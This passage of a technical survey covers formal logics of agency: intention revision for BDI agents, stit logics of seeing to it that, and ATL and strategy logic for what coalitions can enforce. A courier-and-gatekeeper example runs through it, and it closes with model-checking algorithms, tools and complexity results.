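Grant and colleagues use one set of beliefs, with no separate category of weak ones. But when they calculate the value of a set of intentions, they temporarily revise the beliefs by the goals and check which desires follow. The result serves the same purpose as weak beliefs. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, since an agent must be able to work out what it would believe without its intentions but does not need a second database to do so. Storing the weak beliefs would save computation, though the agent would have to update them whenever a belief or an intention changed.

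### From coarse intentions to actions

The intention "Go to Paris in spring" does not fit into a database of dated actions, since it has no exact date and nobody can carry it out in one step. Hierarchical planning can refine it by using a library of methods, each of which breaks a task into smaller ones, until only actions that the agent can execute directly remain. One method might break the trip into booking a train, booking a hotel and travelling. In 2016, Herzig, Laurent Perrussel, Zhanhao Xiao and Dongmo Zhang added a refinement operation to Shoham's databases and compared it with hierarchical planning. Herzig and colleagues also argue that research on intention needs closer links with automated planning.

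The agent should keep the coarse intention after refining it. If the train is cancelled, someone who still intends to go to Paris in spring can look for another train. The agent also needs to record which intentions serve which others. Suppose the courier intends to fetch a key at 9:00 and use it to deliver a parcel at 10:00, and then learns that the room is sealed. The courier drops the delivery, but fetching the key is still coherent, so P5 requires the courier to fetch a key it has no use for. Van Zee and colleagues deliberately leave the purposes of intentions to future work.

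Leask's doctoral thesis, *GROVE*, includes these links. GROVE models intention revision with goal-plan trees, a common structure in agent programming in which each goal branches into alternative plans and a plan may contain further goals. The agent derives possible sequences of steps from each tree and interleaves them in different orders. It discards the combinations it could not execute and commits to the one it most prefers of the rest. If the courier's trees contain both deliveries and a recharge, one combination is to deliver to room B, recharge and then deliver to room C. GROVE can therefore find the repair that the postulates for databases exclude.

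Leask illustrates revision with a rover that collects rocks on Mars. When the rover notices an interesting new rock, it has to consider whether it has room for the rock and whether to leave another behind. If the rock turns out to be the tip of a boulder, the rover gives up collecting it. If a rock falls into the collection bin by accident, the rover no longer has to put it there, even though its plan failed.

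Three plans of four steps each can be interleaved in 34,650 ways, even before the agent considers alternative plans, so Leask adds a bounded version that examines only a sample, and states conditions under which it still commits to a rational course of action. Leask also proves that GROVE is weakly rational in the sense of Grant and colleagues, which requires their first four conditions but not the fifth, on maximal benefit. GROVE replaces that fifth condition with preferences that someone has to supply.

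### Revising the intentions of groups

Motamed, Alechina and colleagues (2026) extend the database view to several agents in *Rational Revision of Group Intentions*, with an intention for each possible group. They also object to operators that make arbitrary choices. Suppose two agents each intend to do x, and a new instruction requires that exactly one of them do it. One of the two intentions must be dropped, but nothing favours either, so the operator returns both repaired sets. Their theorem represents such operators with rankings in which some options are not comparable. The courier would similarly get both of its allowed sets back. This is more transparent than a hidden preference for one of them, but the courier still needs some way of choosing before 9:00.

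With several agents, a system of intentions can be coherent in two senses. It is weakly coherent if the agents can act so that every group fulfils its intention. It is strongly coherent if, in addition, each group's own actions guarantee that its intention is fulfilled, whatever the others do. In one example, Alice and Bob must write a proof and an introduction and then discuss their paper before it is finished.

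| Alice intends to | Bob intends to | Together they intend to | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the proof | Write the introduction | Finish the paper | Strong |
| Write the proof | Write the introduction, then discuss | Finish the paper | Weak only |
| Write the introduction | Write the introduction | Finish the paper | None, since nobody writes the proof |

In the second case Bob cannot guarantee the discussion, because Alice must write the proof first. His intention therefore fails strong coherence, even though Alice intends to write the proof. This is too strict for colleagues who have good reason to rely on each other, while weak coherence would allow Bob to rely on people who have no intention of helping him. Motamed and colleagues mention a condition in between but leave it to future work. Under it, each group must be able to guarantee its goal if the others act on their own intentions.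 Bob's plan would meet this condition, which seems the most natural of the three for people who work together.

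## Logics of seeing to it that something holds (from 1988)

An agent's intentions do not determine what it did. A courier may intend a delivery that somebody else completes, and it may block a corridor without intending to. In 1988 the philosophers Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff asked what it means to say that an agent did something. Their answer refers only to the agent's choices and what those choices guarantee, without naming the act, such as carrying or pushing, or mentioning the agent's state of mind. They shortened "sees to it that" to *stit*, which gave these logics their name.

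### Sentences about doing

Many philosophers, following Donald Davidson, treated actions as a kind of event. Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, objects that philosophers who take this approach neglect the larger sentences that contain action sentences. They analyse "Jones buttered the toast", but they do not explain how the meaning of "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" depends on that sentence. He suggests that this is partly because events, unlike sentences, have no negations.

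Belnap and Perloff therefore represent agency by an operator on sentences, as BEL represents belief. They test whether a sentence reports something an agent did by checking whether it can be paraphrased with "saw to it that". "The courier delivered the parcel" passes because it amounts to "the courier saw to it that the courier delivered the parcel". "The courier weighs forty kilos" fails. They also claim that commands, obligations and abilities always concern sentences that pass this test.

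Brian Chellas had introduced such an operator in 1969, in a dissertation on imperatives. In his semantics, an agent sees to it that p if p is true in every world under the agent's control or responsive to its actions. Belnap complained that nobody in this tradition made clear what the relation between worlds was. In *Time and Modality in the Logic of Agency*, Chellas (1992) replied that one can define Belnap and Perloff's operator using relations of the same sort and operators for time. He is right about the form of the semantics, but Belnap and Perloff's relations are easier to interpret because they are based on agents choosing among possible futures.

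### Choices as sets of histories

Stit logics use branching time, in which several histories can pass through the same moment. "The parcel will arrive" may be true on one history and false on another, so these logics evaluate a sentence relative to both a moment and a history.

For each agent and each moment, the model divides the histories through that moment into separate sets. Each set is one of the agent's choices. In choosing, the agent rules out every history outside the set, but it usually cannot select a single history, because other agents and nature also affect what happens. The choices must meet two conditions:

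- *No choice between undivided histories.* If two histories part only at a later moment, no choice made now can separate them.
- *Independence.* Whatever choice each agent makes, at least one history belongs to all the choices made. No agent can therefore take away another's options at the same moment.

Independence limits how a designer may describe choices. If a doorway has room for only one courier robot, two couriers cannot both have "go through the doorway now" among their choices, because there is no history in which both go through. The designer has to describe each courier's choice as *trying* to go through.

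Suppose the gatekeeper now chooses which corridor to close at the same moment the courier turns. There are four histories, h1 to h4. Each row is a choice by the courier, and each column a choice by the gatekeeper.

| | Gatekeeper closes the right corridor | Gatekeeper closes the left corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Courier turns left | h1: the parcel arrives | h2: the courier gets stuck |
| Courier turns right | h3: the courier gets stuck | h4: the parcel arrives |

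### Three operators

Let □p mean that p is *settled*, or true on every history through the present moment, and let ◇p mean that p is true on at least one of them. Three operators are in common use:

- *Chellas stit:* CSTIT(i, p) is true if p is true on every history in agent i's present choice.
- *Deliberative stit:* DSTIT(i, p) is CSTIT(i, p) ∧ ¬□p. The choice guarantees p, and p was not settled anyway.
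- *Achievement stit:* ASTIT(i, p) is true if an earlier choice by i guaranteed that p would be true at the present time, and p could still have been false at this time when i chose.

The Chellas operator expresses that a choice is sufficient for a result, and it has the simplest logic. Its drawback is that it implies every agent sees to it that two and two make four. Chellas accepted such results in 1969 but found them hard to believe by 1992. The deliberative operator requires the choice to make a difference, so it suits an agent considering what to do. Franz von Kutschera proposed it in 1986, and John Horty later reintroduced it. The achievement operator, which Belnap and Perloff used in 1988, attributes a present state of affairs to an agent's earlier choice.

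Let *arrives* mean that the parcel will arrive. At h1, the courier's choice contains h1 and h2, and the gatekeeper's choice contains h1 and h3. Because *arrives* is false on h2 and h3, neither agent sees to the delivery at h1. The same reasoning at the other histories shows that neither agent *can* see to the delivery alone.

A group's choice is the set of histories that belong to every member's choice. On h1 the pair's choice contains only h1, so the pair sees to the delivery under every definition that applies at this moment. The same pair could also see to it that the courier gets stuck. This is a thin notion of a group, since on h1 the two robots see to the delivery together even if neither knows that the other exists. They would not be a team under Levesque and colleagues' account of joint commitment.

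Chellas proves that whenever ASTIT(i, p), where ASTIT is the achievement operator, is true, exactly one earlier moment of choice makes it true. If a courier takes the correct turn at ten junctions, and could have gone wrong at each, only the choice at the tenth guarantees the delivery. The operator therefore identifies when the delivery became certain but leaves out the nine earlier turns that made it possible.

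No version requires the agent to intend the result. If turning left is bound to scratch the wall and turning right is not, a courier that turns left sees to it that the wall gets scratched. The versions differ on facts that are already settled when the agent acts. In Belnap's example, a helper who sees to the bandaging of an injured man does not thereby see to it that anyone is injured. The deliberative operator gives this result because the injury is already settled, but the Chellas operator implies that the helper does see to it that someone is injured.

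### The axioms

Ming Xu axiomatized the Chellas version without operators for time. His system is sound and complete.

| Axiom | Read aloud |
|---|---|
| The S5 axioms for □ | What is settled is true, and it is settled what is settled and what is not. |
| The S5 axioms for CSTIT(i, …) | What an agent sees to is true, and its choice fixes what it sees to and what it does not. |
| □p → CSTIT(i, p) | Every agent sees to whatever is settled. |
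| (◇CSTIT(1, p₁) ∧ … ∧ ◇CSTIT(n, pₙ)) → ◇(CSTIT(1, p₁) ∧ … ∧ CSTIT(n, pₙ)) | If each agent can see to something, they can all do so at once. |

The last axiom expresses independence. *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* (Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard, 2007) gives a simpler system that doesn't need □ if there are at least two agents, because □p can be defined as CSTIT(1, CSTIT(2, p)). This works in the grid because if p holds along every column that crosses the courier's row, it holds in the whole grid.

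This equivalence has a controversial consequence, namely that no agent can deliberatively see to it that a different agent deliberatively sees to something:

1. Suppose the courier's choice guarantees that the gatekeeper sees to p.
2. By independence, the courier's choice shares a history with each of the gatekeeper's choices.
3. The gatekeeper therefore sees to p whichever choice it makes, so p is true on every history.
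4. But then p is settled, and the gatekeeper does not deliberatively see to it.

Chellas proves a similar result for the achievement operator. He finds it bizarre and suggests giving up independence if necessary. People do say that a manager saw to it that her staff filed their reports. But if the staff could have refused, the manager did not guarantee the filing, and if they could not have refused, it is doubtful that the filing was their own doing. The result is therefore reasonable for a logic of guarantees, but everyday talk of getting others to do things requires a weaker notion of influence.

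### Refraining and doing otherwise

Refraining is more than not doing. Belnap points out that you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but there was nothing you did that amounted to leaving this undone. An agent that refrains from p sees to it that it does not see to p:

DSTIT(i, ¬DSTIT(i, p)).

The histories within one choice always agree about whether the agent sees to p. So if the agent does not see to p, its choice guarantees that it does not. The deliberative operator adds that things could have been different, which means that the agent could have seen to p. Refraining from p is therefore the same as not seeing to p while being able to:

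¬DSTIT(i, p) ∧ ◇DSTIT(i, p).

Belnap also wanted to clarify the old question of whether someone "could have done otherwise". If a father saw to it that his children were educated, could he have seen to it that he did *not* see to this? The answer is always yes for the deliberative operator. If an agent sees to p, p is false on some other history. On that history the agent could have seen to p but does not, so it refrains.

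An agent that could have refrained from seeing to it that p could not necessarily have prevented p. Suppose the courier presses a button that opens a door. If it had left the button alone, the gatekeeper might have opened the door anyway. The courier could have refrained from opening the door, but it could not have seen to it that the door stayed shut. It is easy to confuse these two claims in arguments about free will, but they have different formulas.

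### Ability and lucky choices

A natural definition of ability is the possibility of seeing to something, ◇DSTIT(i, p), but it also counts agents who could succeed only by luck. In the grid, it correctly implies that neither robot can deliver the parcel alone. Now suppose that the gatekeeper has already closed the right corridor and the courier has not looked. Turning left would guarantee the delivery, so the courier counts as able to deliver the parcel, although it doesn't know which way to turn. Similarly, anyone who can press the keys of a safe counts as able to open it, even without knowing the combination.

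Adding knowledge solves the problem if KNOW goes in the right place. Assume that the courier knows which way it is turning but not which corridor is open, and compare two formulas:

- KNOW(i, ◇CSTIT(i, *arrives*)) is true, because in each situation the courier considers possible, one of its choices would work.
- ◇KNOW(i, CSTIT(i, *arrives*)) is false, because whichever way the courier turns, it considers it possible that it is in the closed corridor.

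The second formula is the better account of ability. It requires one choice that works in all the situations the agent cannot tell apart, a condition that logics of strategy also impose. Herzig and Schwarzentruber explain in *Properties of logics of individual and group agency* (2008) that coalition logic, a logic of what groups can achieve, combines possibility, seeing to it and the next time step into one operator. Stit logic keeps them separate, so KNOW can go between ◇ and CSTIT.

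### What ought to be and what an agent ought to do

Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) rejects defining "the agent ought to do p" as "it ought to be that the agent sees to p". Its example is a gambler who has five dollars. If she gambles, she ends up with either ten dollars or nothing, and if she does not, she keeps her five.

In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, something ought to be if it is true on all the best histories. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to gamble. The best history is the one on which she gambles and wins, and on it she sees to it that she gambles, so it ought to be that she gambles. But this hardly shows that she ought to gamble, since she may lose everything and cannot choose to win.

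Horty instead compares choices by dominance. One choice dominates another if its outcome is at least as good whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in at least one case. An agent with finitely many choices ought to see to it that p holds if every undominated choice guarantees p. Gambling is better than keeping the money if she would win and worse if she would lose, so neither choice dominates the other, and she isn't obliged to gamble or to abstain. If she could also burn the money, keeping it would dominate burning it, so she ought not to burn it.

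Dominance correctly separates the two kinds of "ought" but ignores probability, so the gambler has no obligation to gamble even if she is almost certain to win. *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) uses a variant based on expected value to check whether agents that learn from rewards meet their obligations. It translates the agent's decision problem into a stit model so that the optimal actions are the same in both. Under this variant, a gambler who cares only about expected money would be obliged to gamble once her chance of winning exceeded one half. Whether this is better than dominance depends on whether she can afford to lose the five dollars.

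Other recent work uses stit to refine concepts from ethics and law. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) develops proof systems for comparing different readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can". For example, one reading might require only that the agent can fulfil the obligation, and another that the agent can also violate it. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (2025) adds steps in time to represent duties that persist and what the jurist Wesley Hohfeld called legal *powers*, which are abilities to change people's rights and duties. The logic is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can determine whether any formula is satisfiable.

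### The next step and knowingly doing

With the Chellas and deliberative operators, what an agent sees to is true at the moment of choice, which is awkward for ordinary acts because their effects take time. In Jan Broersen's version, XSTIT, the formula XSTIT(i, p) means that agent i's present choice guarantees that p will be true in the next state. If the formula holds, p is settled once that state arrives.

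An agent *knowingly* does p if KNOW(i, XSTIT(i, p)) is true. A courier that hits a vase in a dark corridor may see to it that the vase breaks without knowing it. Criminal law makes much of such differences, and Broersen applied the logic to degrees of guilt. Meyer and colleagues discuss three further principles:

- An agent cannot know what another agent is choosing at the same moment, unless that choice is settled.
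- All an agent can know about the next state is what it knows that it sees to itself.
- If an agent knowingly sees to p, it will know p in the next state.

The principles suit a strict notion of knowledge, on which another agent's free choice is always uncertain. They are too strict for everyday knowledge, because people often claim to know that a reliable colleague is about to lock the door. The third principle assumes that the agent remembers what it has just done.

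### Belief, desire and intention in stit

Caroline Semmling and Heinrich Wansing added belief, desire and intention to Chellas stit in 2008. They used neighbourhood semantics, as Su and colleagues had done, and imposed few conditions. An agent cannot intend something impossible or intend both p and ¬p. But the logic allows three intentions that conflict only as a group, such as p, p → q and ¬q. A courier with enough battery charge for any two of three deliveries, but not all three, could therefore intend all three. Meyer and colleagues note that such cases are easy to exclude in the models, but that it is unclear which axioms would exclude them.

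Semmling and Wansing also require that an agent who intends p also intends p ∨ q. This makes intention closed under logical consequence, so someone who intends to see a dentist intends that there be dentists. Their logic also does not connect the attitudes with agency. It can express that an agent intends to see to it that p, but no axiom relates this intention to what the agent then chooses.

Emiliano Lorini and François Schwarzentruber also used stit in a theory of regret. With two agents, agent i could have prevented p if p is true and the other agent does not see to it that p. Agent i regrets p if it desires ¬p and knows that it could have prevented p. On h2 the courier gets stuck, but the gatekeeper's choice alone does not guarantee this, so the courier could have prevented it by turning right. If the courier learns this afterwards, it has grounds for regret.

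Meyer and colleagues object that this definition treats an agent who could have prevented either of two outcomes, but not both, as able to have prevented both. Suppose a guard could have stopped one prisoner at exit 1 or another at exit 2, but could not have been at both exits. The definition implies that he could have prevented both escapes. They also question whether an agent really has an alternative if it depends on the other agent's choice staying fixed. The courier is an example, since it had no choice that guaranteed the delivery. This second problem matters a great deal for blame but little for regret, which people feel in hindsight.

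### Why groups make the logic undecidable

Balbiani and colleagues prove that the satisfiability problem for stit logic without operators for time is NP-complete with one agent, as it is for ordinary propositional logic. The problem is harder with two or more agents. It is then NEXPTIME-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions one can check in exponential time. Both results hold for the Chellas and the deliberative operators.

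Operators for arbitrary groups make the problem harder still. Herzig and Schwarzentruber prove that with three or more agents, no algorithm can decide for every formula whether it is satisfiable, and no finite set of axioms, with the usual rules, is complete. Their proof treats the choices of three agents as coordinates in a three-dimensional space. The operator for "everyone except agent 1" fixes two coordinates and leaves the third free, so it describes movement along one axis. Logicians already knew that the logic of such movements is undecidable in three dimensions.

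These results are about finding a model, so a designer can still check a formula in a given finite model. Satisfiability is also easier for some fragments, and is again NP-complete if the formulas mention only groups that form a chain, each contained in the next. This restriction would suit a team that grows one member at a time, but not one whose members form overlapping subgroups.

### Who is responsible

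A simple criterion based on stit holds an agent responsible for what it deliberatively sees to. On h2, this makes nobody individually responsible for the stuck courier, because neither robot's choice guaranteed it. If being able to prevent the outcome is enough for responsibility, both robots are responsible, since either could have avoided it by choosing differently while the other's choice stayed the same. Philosophers call the first verdict a responsibility gap and the second diffusion of responsibility.

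*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) studies these problems for decisions that agents make one after another. The order matters in the courier's case too, because if the gatekeeper waits until the courier has turned left and then closes the left corridor, it sees to it that the courier gets stuck, and the gap disappears. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers systems with probabilistic outcomes. Plain stit is ill suited to these because an agent sees to an outcome only by guaranteeing it, so it does not distinguish a gatekeeper that makes it 99% likely that the courier will get stuck from one that makes it 1% likely. Neither sees to it that the courier gets stuck.

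The requirement that things could have gone differently is also disputed. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides on his own to do something, while somebody else stands ready to force him if he hesitates. The man seems responsible, although the result would have come about anyway. If the result is settled, the deliberative operator does not count him as seeing to it. The Chellas operator does, but it also counts every bystander. To single him out, a theory would have to refer to how the result came about, which the original stit operators were designed to leave out.

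## What groups of agents can enforce (from 1997)

Stit operators describe what an agent's present choice guarantees. But most goals take many choices, and each may depend on what the other agents have done so far. In 1997 the computer scientists Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced a logic for such cases, ATL, in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, which they expanded into a journal article in 2002. ATL describes what a coalition can enforce by following a strategy, no matter what the other agents do.

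Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) was designed to verify open systems, whose behaviour depends partly on an environment that the designer does not control. In computation tree logic (CTL), a formula can state only that something happens in some possible future or in all of them. Engineers had used CTL to state that no processor in a certain computer ever loses access to a memory cell for good. Their formula required that there always be *some* possible future in which processor a reads the cell. That can be true even if a can read the cell only when every other processor cooperates. In ATL, the formula ⟨⟨a⟩⟩F *read* means that a can ensure that it eventually reads the cell, whatever the other processors do.

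### Concurrent game structures

ATL's models are called concurrent game structures. Such a model has:

- a finite set of agents and a finite set of states
- a list of the basic sentences that are true in each state
- at least one available move for each agent in each state
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every combination of moves, one from each agent.

All agents move at the same time and know the current state, though later logics drop the assumption about knowledge. A game is turn-based if, in every state, at most one agent has more than one move.

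The courier and the gatekeeper can play such a game with five states. In *Hall*, the courier either waits or walks to the fork, while the gatekeeper chooses which corridor to close. If the courier walks, the next state is *ForkL* when the left corridor is open and *ForkR* when the right one is. At the fork the courier must turn left or right, which takes it to *RoomB* or *Stuck*, where it stays. If the gate is slow, the gatekeeper cannot move it once the courier has reached the fork. If the gate is fast, the gatekeeper chooses again at the same moment as the courier turns.

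A strategy for an agent gives its move for every finite sequence of states the game may have gone through. The main operator is then defined as follows:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at a state if the members of coalition A have strategies, one each, such that ψ is true on every history that can result when they follow them.

In ATL, ψ has exactly one temporal operator on the outside:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p: A can force p to be true in the next state.
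- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G p: A can keep p true from now on.
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(p U q): A can bring about q at some point and keep p true until then.

⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p, "A can eventually bring about p", is the case of "until" in which nothing has to stay true in the meantime. If A contains all the agents, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means the same as CTL's E, because together they can pick any history. If A is empty, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ means the same as CTL's A, "on all histories". With a single agent, these are the only two coalitions, so ATL is just CTL.

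With the fast gate, the courier in *Hall* cannot force a delivery, because the gatekeeper might close whichever corridor the courier enters. But the gatekeeper cannot prevent a delivery either, since the courier might take the other corridor. In a turn-based game, by contrast, if a coalition cannot enforce a result, the remaining agents can enforce the opposite.

Alur and colleagues illustrate the difference from CTL with a train that must ask a controller for permission to enter a crossing. CTL can express that there is a future in which the train stays outside, while ATL can also express who can keep it there. In this example, the controller can keep out a train that has no permission, and the train can stay out whatever the controller does. The train cannot guarantee that it will enter, because the controller may refuse every request. The train can guarantee entry under a fairness condition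 that requires a controller facing requests infinitely often to grant infinitely many of them. A weaker condition, which applies only if a request stays pending continuously, is not enough, because the controller can satisfy it by refusing each request at once, which ends the request.

### Coalition logic and stit

Marc Pauly developed coalition logic at about the same time, starting from game theory. It has one operator for what a coalition can achieve in a single round, and this operator is equivalent to ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X. Its most characteristic axiom concerns coalitions A and B that have no members in common:

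(⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p ∧ ⟨⟨B⟩⟩X q) → ⟨⟨A ∪ B⟩⟩X(p ∧ q).

If coalition A can force p and coalition B can force q, then together they can force both p and q. The coalitions must not overlap, because a courier that can enter either the left or the right corridor cannot enter both at once. This axiom is closely related to independence in stit logic.

In 2006 Jan Broersen, Andreas Herzig and Nicolas Troquard turned this resemblance into a translation. For a single round, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X p becomes

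◇CSTIT(A, X p),

which means that A has a possible choice that guarantees p in the next state. A longer goal needs more than one choice, so for full ATL they used a version of stit with discrete time in which agents choose whole strategies, adapted from Horty. They proved that an ATL formula is satisfiable exactly when its translation is.

Stit can express more than ATL, because a stit formula can omit the ◇ and state that A *is* seeing to something. ATL can describe the courier's power to deliver the parcel but has no formula for the courier exercising that power. Requiring the ◇ does have the benefit of decidability. Coalition logic, whose translation into stit places every group operator directly after a ◇, is decidable, unlike stit with unrestricted group operators.

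### Computing what a coalition can force

The model-checking algorithm reduces a strategy for the whole future to a series of single moves. Its basic step is the function Pre. A state belongs to Pre(A, S) if the members of A have moves there that put the next state in the set S, whatever moves the others make. To find where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is true, the algorithm does the following:

1. Start with the set of states where p is true.
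2. Add every state in Pre(A, S), where S is the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

The final set is called a fixed point because another round leaves it unchanged. The algorithm must stop because the set only grows and there are finitely many states. The algorithm is correct because A can eventually bring about p exactly when p is already true or A can force a next state from which it can eventually bring about p.

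The table shows the set after each round for three formulas. In each case the goal is F *delivered*.

| Round | Courier alone, slow gate | Courier alone, fast gate | Both together, fast gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | RoomB | RoomB | RoomB |
| 1 | RoomB, ForkL, ForkR | RoomB (no change) | RoomB, ForkL, ForkR |
| 2 | RoomB, ForkL, ForkR, Hall | – | RoomB, ForkL, ForkR, Hall |
| 3 | No change | – | No change |

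With the slow gate, the first round adds both fork states because the courier can see which corridor is open and turn that way. The second round adds *Hall* because walking leads to one of the fork states whichever corridor the gatekeeper closes. The algorithm never adds *Stuck*. With the fast gate, the courier has no safe turn at the fork, so the first round adds nothing and the algorithm stops.

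For "always", the algorithm works in the other direction, removing states instead of adding them. To find where the gatekeeper can keep the parcel from ever arriving, it starts with every state except *RoomB*:

- Start: Hall, ForkL, ForkR, Stuck
- Round 1: Hall, Stuck. At the fork, the courier may turn into the open corridor.
- Round 2: Stuck. From *Hall*, the courier may walk to the fork, which is no longer in the set.
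- Round 3: no change.

These sets are the same for both gates. So with the fast gate, neither the courier's final set nor the gatekeeper's contains *Hall*, which confirms that neither agent can force the outcome.

The algorithm also produces a strategy if it records the move that brought each state into the set. For the slow-gate courier, the strategy is "walk from the hall, then turn into the open corridor". This rule depends only on the current state. Alur and colleagues point out that such memory-free strategies are always enough for ATL, so a program can store them as a table.

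### What the checking costs

Model checking for ATL takes time proportional to the number of transitions in the model multiplied by the length of the formula. This is the same bound as for CTL, but a game can have many more transitions. If ten agents have two moves each, every state has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of moves.

The bound also assumes an explicit list of all the states. Designers usually write a program with variables instead, and 20 yes-or-no variables produce more than a million states. Alur and colleagues add a difficulty specific to games with simultaneous moves, which is that even one application of Pre can be hard when the description is this compact. In CTL, one step of "on some history" only requires finding values for the variables that make a formula true, whereas in a game one must find moves for A that work against every combination of moves by the others. This alternation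 between "there is" and "for all" can require polynomial space, or even nondeterministic exponential time, with only two agents.

ATL* lifts the restriction to one temporal operator per coalition. The formula

⟨⟨courier⟩⟩(GF *inB* ∧ GF *inC*)

means that the courier can visit rooms B and C again and again forever, which ATL cannot express. If both rooms open off the same hall, the courier has to remember which one it visited last, so a memory-free strategy no longer works. The checking becomes much more expensive too. The problem is complete for doubly exponential time, because the algorithm translates the temporal formula into an automaton that may have doubly exponentially many states. For formulas of limited length, the time is still polynomial in the size of the model.

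Satisfiability is harder than model checking for ATL. In 2006 Dirk Walther, Carsten Lutz, Frank Wolter and Michael Wooldridge proved it complete for exponential time, again the same as for CTL. For ATL*, satisfiability and model checking are both complete for doubly exponential time.

### Forgotten strategies and missing preferences

When one coalition operator stands inside another, ATL forgets the outer strategy. Sometimes this is what one wants. With the slow gate, the following formula is true in *Hall*:

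⟨⟨courier⟩⟩G(¬*delivered* ∧ ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F *delivered*).

It means that the courier can hold back the parcel forever by waiting in the hall, while always remaining able to deliver it. Under the inner operator, the courier can then abandon that strategy and walk.

The forgetting is a problem when others rely on a strategy. Suppose the courier facing the fast gate commits itself to walking to the fork and turning left. The gatekeeper can then have the parcel delivered by leaving the left corridor open, or get the courier stuck by closing it. Placing ⟨⟨gatekeeper⟩⟩F *delivered* and ⟨⟨gatekeeper⟩⟩F *stuck* inside ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩ does not express this. Under the inner operators the courier is no longer bound by its plan and can turn either way, so the gatekeeper does not have both powers in any state. Alur and colleagues state that even ATL* has no equivalent for a formula of this shape, with "always"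 in place of "eventually". This is a serious gap for a theory of commitment, because an agent's commitment is useful to others mainly through what they can do while it lasts.

ATL also does not model what the other agents want. ⟨⟨courier⟩⟩F *delivered* is false with the fast gate even if the gatekeeper wants to help, because the definition requires the courier to be able to succeed whatever the gatekeeper does. This standard is right for a security system but too pessimistic for most dealings between agents with goals of their own.

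Strategy logic answers both problems by giving strategies names. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Henzinger and Nir Piterman introduced it in 2007 for two players who take turns, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, extended it to many agents who move at once. In their language, ∃x means "there is a strategy x", and (a, x) means that agent a follows x. The courier's commitment to turning left then makes the following formula true:

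∃x (courier, x)[∃y (gatekeeper, y) F *delivered* ∧ ∃z (gatekeeper, z) F *stuck*].

The courier follows the same strategy x in both halves, while the gatekeeper changes its own.

The logic can also define a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing only its own. Let C be the courier's goal and D the gatekeeper's, each a temporal formula:

∃x ∃y (courier, x)(gatekeeper, y)[(∃z (courier, z) C → C) ∧ (∃z (gatekeeper, z) D → D)].

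In words, there are strategies x and y such that, if either agent could reach its goal by switching while the other keeps its strategy, it already reaches that goal. Suppose the courier wants the parcel delivered and the gatekeeper wants the courier stuck. With the fast gate there is no equilibrium, because the courier could switch to the turn that works against any fixed strategy of the gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper could then switch and close the corridor. If both want the parcel delivered, there are equilibria, and the parcel arrives in all of them. In ATL the courier has the same power in both cases, whereas strategy logic distinguishes them. The preferences are still crude, since each agent has only one goal, which it either reaches or fails to reach.

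This expressiveness makes model checking harder. Mogavero and colleagues prove that the problem is non-elementary in the length of the formula. No tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the time, because the height grows with each switch between "there is a strategy" and "for all strategies". The time remains polynomial in the size of the model. In the fragment with a single temporal goal at a time, checking is no harder than for ATL*, although the fragment can express more. Equilibrium formulas fall outside this fragment because they compare several goals, but they switch quantifiers only once, so checking them is far from the worst case.

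### Tools and applications

Alur and colleagues report a model checker for ATL in a suite called MOCHA. The checker stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams, compact representations of yes-or-no conditions, so one operation can handle many states at once. MCMAS, a later tool, can also check statements about knowledge. *ATL\*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025) presents the first tool made specifically for ATL\* and compares the tools in the field as follows.

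| Logic | Time for model checking | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | Polynomial | MCMAS |
| ATL* | Doubly exponential | ATL\*AS |
| Strategy logic with one goal at a time | Doubly exponential | MCMAS-SL[1G] |
| Full strategy logic | Non-elementary | MCMAS-SLK |

The new tool was compared with MCMAS-SL[1G] on a scheduling problem in which several processes compete for one resource. With six processes, the model had only 257 states, but MCMAS-SL[1G] took almost 17 hours, while the new tool took 21 seconds. With two processes, MCMAS-SL[1G] was faster. These results cover one family of problems, so the size of the gap may not carry over to others, but they show that tools with the same worst-case bound can perform very differently in practice.

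Checking is easier if every run of the system ends after finitely many steps. With this restriction, the tool checked a simple counter model with over three million states in under 90 minutes. Long formulas were still an obstacle. On a model with about a thousand states, the largest formula it could check had 18 nested goals. With 19, every program for building the automaton ran out of resources.

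The main application is a computer network with five servers, one attacker and two defenders who share a budget. The tool calculated the smallest budget with which the defenders can guarantee that a server is not compromised at the end of ten steps. This minimum ranged from 10 to 14 units, depending on the rule defenders use to judge how suspicious a server looks. These figures may be too low because ATL* assumes that defenders can see everything the attacker does, and real defenders cannot. The model compensates by restricting which actions are available at each level of suspicion, but the defenders' choice among those actions may still depend on facts that real defenders could not see.

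Two other recent papers add numbers to the logic. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025) applies a probabilistic version of ATL, and *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees* (2026) adds guarantees about long-run average payoffs. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) calls ATL* the dominant specification language for multi-agent verification tools, but its own system checks individual messages against fixed rules while the agents run, rather than using model checking. This proves less but is fast enough for live use.

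### Generating plans for BDI agents

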